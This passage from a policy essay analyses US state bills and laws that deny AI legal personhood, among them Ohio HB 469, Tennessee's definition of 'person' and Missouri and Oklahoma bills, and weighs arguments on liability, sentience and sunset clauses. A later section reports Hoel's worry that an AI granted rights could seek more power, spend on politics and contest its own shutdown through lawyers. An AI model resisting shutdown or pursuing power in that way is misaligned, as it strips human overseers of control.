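
The committee held three hearings in October and November 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists two supporters besides Claggett, one opponent and two "interested parties", who took neither side.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the bill because it would close what he called a dangerous loophole, by which a corporation could deploy an AI system, let it cause financial or physical harm, and then disclaim responsibility for what its "AI agent" had done. John Crisp, founder of a Toledo company called FalconForge AI, told the committee that every algorithm has "a human author, a human deployer, and a human beneficiary", and that these people must remain answerable. He wanted the bill to require audit trails showing which person made each decision, when, and on what data.

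Crisp's addition would do more for accountability than most of the bill, because with a proper audit trail a court could see whether Dan had read documents before signing them. But Crisp's premise doesn't always hold, since an agent's author may be anonymous or dead. The bill doesn't provide for an agent that still controls a cryptocurrency wallet when nobody can identify the person responsible for it.

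The opponent was David Edmonson of TechNet, an industry group whose members include several leading AI firms. TechNet called the liability provisions "an existential risk" for developers and said that product liability law already covered defective design. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, was an interested party. He thought the bill commendable but wanted four changes, including a narrower definition of AI and an exemption for open-source developers, who give their software away and could barely afford the liability.

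### Does the law already hold people responsible?

Critics outside the hearings agreed with TechNet that existing law is good enough. The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* points to Ohio's rules on negligence and consumer protection. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one injury, and that saying AI cannot be liable does not make companies' liability clearer.

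A Canadian case suggests that courts don't need a statute on AI personhood to hold a company responsible for its chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling doesn't bind Ohio courts, but an Ohio judge seems unlikely to find the argument more persuasive.

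Scott told the committee that product liability law generally excludes software because it is not tangible personal property. If he is right, TechNet's assurance is worth little for most AI products, and victims would have to prove negligence instead. The bill may not help them much, since it makes developers liable for defects only "consistent with principles of product liability", and those principles could also exclude software. In the legislative budget office's *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, Meeker (2025) wrote that the bill might clarify liability to some extent and so make cases easier for courts.

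Some scholars have the opposite worry, that sometimes no human will be at fault, which is also part of the practical case for AI personhood. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that advanced systems should be able to own property and make contracts, partly so that they have something that can legally be taken away. In a 2026 Boise State Public Radio broadcast, David Gunkel said some legal scholars want to revive Roman slave law for such systems, an idea that makes him uncomfortable. Under that law, slaves could run businesses with funds that legally belonged to their masters.

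On a plain reading, House Bill 469's harm clause makes the owner or user responsible whether or not anyone was at fault. This is a simpler answer to the problem of the blameless owner, though it is harsh on a user who did nothing wrong. The rule would work equally well without the ban on personhood. California's law against blaming an autonomous AI, for instance, doesn't address personhood. The liability argument is a good reason for liability rules but a much weaker one for declaring that AI can never be a person. The argument has support in both parties. Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, wants to stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

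### Spellcheck, bionic limbs and sentience

Nearly everyone who examined the bill's definition of AI thought it was too broad. Scott said it would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. The Consumer Choice Center said it would also cover trading bots, loan algorithms and smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital assets automatically).

The bill's broad definition of AI is harmless in the ban on personhood, because denying personhood to software such as spellcheck hurts nobody, but it matters for the duties the bill imposes. A company that makes navigation software might have to report serious car crashes to authorities the bill does not name and show that it had supervised the software. The Consumer Choice Center's fear that the bill would void smart contracts seems exaggerated, since a smart contract can work without being a legal entity. The Center makes a better point about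 money that a smart contract holds for a buyer and a seller until a sale goes through. The bill would attribute that money to whoever is responsible for the program, who may have no claim to it.

Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, ask whether a veteran with an AI-driven bionic limb could still legally marry. The veteran almost certainly could, because the bill bars AI systems from marrying, and a person with an AI-driven limb is still a natural person.

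Their argument about sentience is stronger. Whether a creature has feelings is a question of fact, and the law can bar people from marrying animals without declaring that animals have no feelings. They contrast House Bill 469, under which no test result could ever count, with the model American statute on brain death, which relies on medical indicators.

A supporter could say that the declaration is a legal fiction, like the personhood of a company. The words "for all purposes under the laws of this state" suggest that it governs how Ohio's courts treat AI and doesn't describe what goes on inside a machine. That defence works for most of the clause, but it doesn't explain why the fiction is needed, since the bans on marriage, office, property and liability would all operate without it. Its main effect would be on protections for AI itself. Under the declaration, robots have no welfare to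 protect, so Ohio would have to repeal or override it before passing something like Kurki's Robot Welfare Act.

Scott objected to the word "nonsentient" for a different reason. He said animals are sentient without being rational decision makers, so the bill should refer to consciousness, by which he meant autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness. The bill already rules out consciousness, so his change would narrow the declaration only if it also removed "nonsentient".

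### Where the bill stands

After the hearings, Claggett, who chairs the committee considering his bill, told Evans that amendments were coming, including a tighter definition of AI. In April 2026 the Ohio House website still showed only the original text, with the bill in committee. As of August, the committee listed no hearings after the third, held on November 13, 2025, and the bill had not come to a vote.

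The two-year session ends with 2026, and any bill that has not passed by then dies. *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported on November 9 that lawmakers were unlikely to pass AI rules before their December deadline. Unless both chambers pass House Bill 469 within weeks, a legislator will have to reintroduce it in 2027, with a new number and new hearings.

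## Tennessee and the bills of 2026, and the dispute over closing the question

Tennessee's 2026 law, like North Dakota's, relies on a definition. It excludes AI and other machines from the meaning of "person" in the Tennessee Code, but doesn't forbid anyone to grant them personhood.

The definition determines who counts as a "person" in other statutes. If a statute punishes "a person who" commits fraud, for example, prosecutors have to find a human being or a company to charge. In negligence and contract cases, where judges developed much of the law, the definition is only strong evidence of what the legislature wants.

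### From four definitions to one

Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody, both Republicans, filed the bill in February 2025. The original text, in LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837 Latest Draft* (2025), defined four terms. "Person" included corporations, firms, companies and associations but not AI, and "life" and "natural person" also excluded AI. "Human being" meant any living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, including the unborn "from fertilization to full gestation".

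The last definition could have led to a dispute over whether an embryo was a natural person, although the bill was about machines. The bill defined "human being" and "natural person" in the same words, except that only the definition of "human being" mentioned the unborn. One lawyer could have argued that an embryo was a natural person because it was a living member of the species, and another could have replied that the drafters deliberately left the unborn out of that definition. The definition of "life" had a simpler flaw, which was that it described what distinguishes animals from inorganic matter and omitted plants.

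The Senate dropped all of this on April 6, 2026, with an amendment that rewrote the bill to define only "person", according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The final law therefore does not mention embryos. The Senate passed the shorter version that day, 26 to 6, and the House passed it two days later, 93 to 2. Governor Bill Lee then signed it, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026). LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* dates final passage to April 23, and FastDemocracy records that the bill became Public Chapter 781 on April 28. The original version was to take effect as soon as it became law.

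The amendment also removed the distinction Pody seems to have cared about most, leaving a law that doesn't separate machines from "God-created life". He called for that distinction in a press release, Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, where he argued that states have a responsibility to define "what life actually is".

Reneau's reasons were more practical. She pointed to chatbots on election ballots, companies experimenting with AI chief executives, and people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to a chatbot. The law might help with the first two, if the statutes on candidates and company officers require a "person" and don't define the word differently. It does nothing about the suicides, because a chatbot can harm a teenager whether or not the law considers it a person. In the same session, Tennessee banned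 AI therapy chatbots, but an amendment effectively killed a broader chatbot safety bill, according to AI Law Wiki. That bill was much more relevant to the suicides than the personhood law was.

### Bills in six other states

Oklahoma's House passed an AI personhood bill, House Bill 3546, by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (LexBlog, 2026). The bill then stalled in the Senate, as did two other AI bills by its sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard. Maynard told HPPR that he had needed to explain to a lot of people why the bills were necessary, and that he might bring some of the ideas back (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*).

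Maynard said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". He worried mainly that companies would shift liability to AI. In Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he gave the example of a company that blames its self-driving technology for a crash, and said the bill would also hold companies responsible for what their chatbots tell children.

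The hammer comparison describes current law well, but it is a weak argument for a new law, because states didn't need a statute on the personhood of hammers to hold the people who use them responsible. Michael Froomkin told SAN that personhood for a program would create serious problems of responsibility, but that it isn't the most pressing issue. In some states it's unclear whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and the liability rules for the two are very different. Settling that question would help a parent suing a chatbot company more than Maynard's bill would.

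President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which discouraged states from regulating AI, does not address personhood. Maynard thought none of his bills conflicted with the order, since none regulated how businesses use AI. A definition like Tennessee's also puts no obvious burden on companies.

The bills most similar to Ohio's are in Missouri. Two House bills, *HB 1746* (Representative Miller) and *HB 1769* (Representative Amato), are both called the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act. They would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law and deny them personhood and marriage. A similar Senate bill from Mike Moon, a Republican, would also bar AI from holding company office or holding title to real estate, intellectual property or digital assets. A Senate committee heard Moon's bill in March 2026, according to Didonna's *Bills would prohibit AI from being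 spouses, therapists and managers* (2026).

The wording probably didn't originate in Ohio. *HB 1462*, from the Missouri House of Representatives, shows that Amato sponsored the act in that state's 2025 session, which ended months before Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469 in Ohio.

Legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri instead copied Utah, and their bills repeat its eleven categories and its definitions, according to The Regulatory Review. Representative Hunter Abell introduced Washington's bill three months after voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024. He called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". As with the Great Salt Lake in Utah, the dispute in Everett had nothing to do with AI.

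The Kentucky bill that Adrielle Camuel announced in September 2026 would also confirm that AI is not a person, but it mainly targets people who use AI to commit crimes, according to Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

Criminal law already covers most cases of people using AI to commit crimes. Prosecutors can convict an adult who sends a child to steal, even though the child is innocent, and a computer program is a simpler case. The difficult case is an AI agent that breaks into a computer system nobody told it to attack. Most serious crimes require intent or something close to it. A user who neither intended nor foresaw the attack is not using the AI to avoid blame, so a rule about people who use AI to commit crimes wouldn't apply to that user.

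The table compares the laws and bills. The last column shows only whether each one separately bans AI from owning property, since denying an AI personhood already implies that it can't own anything.

| State | Year | Status | What the text does | Separate property ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Law | Forbids personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, nature and objects | No |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Law | Excludes AI from the definition of "person" | No |
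| Utah | 2024 | Law | Forbids state and local bodies to grant or recognise personhood in eleven categories | No |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Law | Excludes AI, software and machines from the definition of "person" | No |
| Ohio | 2025 | In House committee | Forbids personhood, marriage and company office; declares AI nonsentient | Yes |
| Missouri (Moon's bill) | 2026 | Heard in Senate committee | Forbids personhood, marriage and company office; declares AI non-sentient | Yes |
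| Oklahoma | 2026 | Passed House, stalled in Senate | Forbids personhood | None reported |
| Washington, South Carolina, Missouri (Utah's list) | 2025–2026 | Introduced | Forbids personhood in Utah's eleven categories | No |
| Kentucky | 2026 | Announced | Denies personhood; stops people using AI as a shield from criminal liability | None reported |

### Can a statute close the question?

Tony Rost, who runs a group called The Harder Problem, argued in The Regulatory Review in June 2026 that every such law "closes the question of AI personhood permanently". None of the laws has a sunset clause, which would make it lapse on a set date unless legislators renewed it. They also don't provide for scientific review or distinguish between today's AI and later systems.

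A later legislature can repeal any of these laws, so "permanently" is too strong. Even without repealing its law, Tennessee's legislature could create a legal status for certain AI systems and provide that the general definition doesn't apply to them. To prevent legislators from undoing a ban by an ordinary vote, a state would have to put it in its constitution.

Rost's argument about inertia is better. Statutes tend to stay in force until someone with votes or money wants them repealed, and AI systems can't vote. Meanwhile, Utah's courts can't recognise an AI as a person, whatever evidence they hear.

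His main proposal is a ten-year sunset clause. Supporters of the bans would lose very little by it. If Tennessee's definition lapsed in 2036, AI would return to its earlier legal position, in which it wasn't a person either. In Ohio and Missouri, the clause should apply only to the ban and the declaration about sentience, because otherwise the liability rules would lapse too.

The benefit might also be small, because a deadline makes legislators vote without requiring them to study the question. Rost's model is the PATRIOT Act, the 2001 surveillance law, and Congress renewed its temporary provisions several times before some lapsed in 2020.

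At a minimum, Rost proposes requiring the legislature to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies finds that scientific understanding of AI's cognitive states has materially changed. This seems better than a fixed review date, because nobody knows when the evidence will change. However, it would cover only the moral case for AI personhood. The practical case, about property and compensation, could become stronger without any discovery about what machines feel.

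Rost also praises the United Kingdom for setting up a committee on animal sentience "rather than legislating which species qualify", but Britain did both. Its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs, and it lets a minister add other invertebrates. This is arguably a better model for Rost's purposes than the one he describes, because it gives a definite answer now that is easy to change later.

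### The survey of AI researchers

Rost gives 25 to 30 percent as AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will have subjective experience within a decade, but this range seems to combine two groups. In the original survey, by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025), the researchers' median was 25 percent by 2034, and the 30 percent came from a separate sample of the American public.

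The researchers' median for 2100 was 70 percent. That figure supports Rost's case better than the one he used, because a statute with no end date could still be in force then. He concedes that the ten-year estimate does not warrant precautionary rules. He objects that a bill declaring AI non-conscious has the same wording whether the declaration is true or false, and includes no mechanism for correction.

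That complaint is fair to the Ohio and Missouri bills, which make claims about sentience and consciousness, but not to the enacted laws of Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee, which deny AI a legal status without making any claim about its experiences. Denying a status may be unwise, but it isn't a factual error. Rost treats all nine states he discusses as if they had legislated about consciousness. He also listed Tennessee's bill as pending two months after it became law.

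Rost's historical warning is weaker. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using federal money to promote gun control. The ban didn't cover research, but funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 percent, he says, and took 24 years to recover. He fears that regulators will likewise treat AI's inner states as a settled question. But the gun law restricted how an agency could spend its own budget, so the agency had good reason to be careful. The AI laws don't threaten anyone's funding, as he admits.

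### The "rights monster"

In *The Rights Monster*, neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, warn that legislators may grant AI a few convenient rights and then be unable to stop granting more.

They consider two routes to personhood. The first is natural personhood, which they argue human beings have because each is a rational subject whose good and bad experiences belong to one self that lasts over time. To qualify this way, an AI would need the same kind of unified and lasting consciousness, with strong positive and negative feelings. Brief experiences spread across thousands of copies of a program would not be enough, since no single subject would exist to hold the rights.

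This demanding test is better suited to deciding who counts as a person than who should be protected from cruelty. A mouse may have no lasting sense of self, yet most people think it wrong to torture one. A machine that failed the test could still have a claim to protection under something like Kurki's Robot Welfare Act.

They consider the second route, the corporate one, more dangerous. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, argues that giving AI rights means losing human control, because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. Like Liebman, he warns that AI systems with the vote could outnumber human voters. He expects some systems to use almost any right they receive to argue for more.

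The history of corporations partly supports this argument. Corporations began with modest powers to own property and make contracts, and American companies can now spend money to influence elections. But after more than a century of personhood they still can't vote or marry, so the expansion of their rights has had limits. Hoel would reply that AI is different, because people see a chatbot as human much more easily than they see a company that way, and the chatbot can argue on its own behalf.

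The argument is most convincing about AI-run companies, which don't require any new right for AI. Hoel and Aguirre say Delaware is exploring an entity like a limited liability company, with a single member and an AI agent in full control. The AI would decide how to use the company's rights, including its right to spend money on politics. None of the four enacted laws clearly prevents this.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer part of the objection about control by arguing that the government could require an off-switch even if some future AI systems were natural persons under American law. Courts already balance one person's rights against the safety of others, and due process governs both whether and how the state may restrict a right. They argue that a reversible shutdown would usually be lawful if it preserved the system's current state and its weights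 (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), while permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rights would make shutdown illegal. It is a weaker answer to Hoel's concern about power, because an AI with money and political allies could do a lot before anyone decided to switch it off. The AI could also pay lawyers to contest the decision.

### What Hoel and Aguirre want instead

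Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems. They also want AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable by humans in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. These ideas resemble the audit trails John Crisp proposed for Ohio's bill and would help courts in the same way.

Their most unusual recommendation is to build "qualiaphobic" AI, neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. (Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia".) Hoel argues that people who deny AI personhood should, to be morally consistent, avoid building an AI that deserves it. But engineers would need to know which designs avoid consciousness, and scientists still disagree about what produces it. Engineers could at least avoid designs that several leading theories associate with consciousness.

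The same idea appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition drafted in New Orleans in January and released in March. Under its personhood clause, AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood", and developers should not design them so that they deserve it. The second requirement implies that an AI could deserve personhood, but the declaration makes no exception for one that does.

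Under a separate clause, AI must not shield those who deploy it from liability. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has an unusually broad coalition of signatories, including the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. Their signatures are weaker evidence of support for a personhood ban than they appear, because signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of more than thirty principles.

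Hoel argues from what current AI systems are like and the danger of giving them power, and he doesn't want to rule out AI personhood merely because a machine is made of silicon. He wants to reserve rights for human beings and their organisations "at least in the short-term", whereas Pody's distinction between machines and God-created life has no time limit. A legislator who accepted Hoel's reasons could vote for a ban with Rost's sunset clause.
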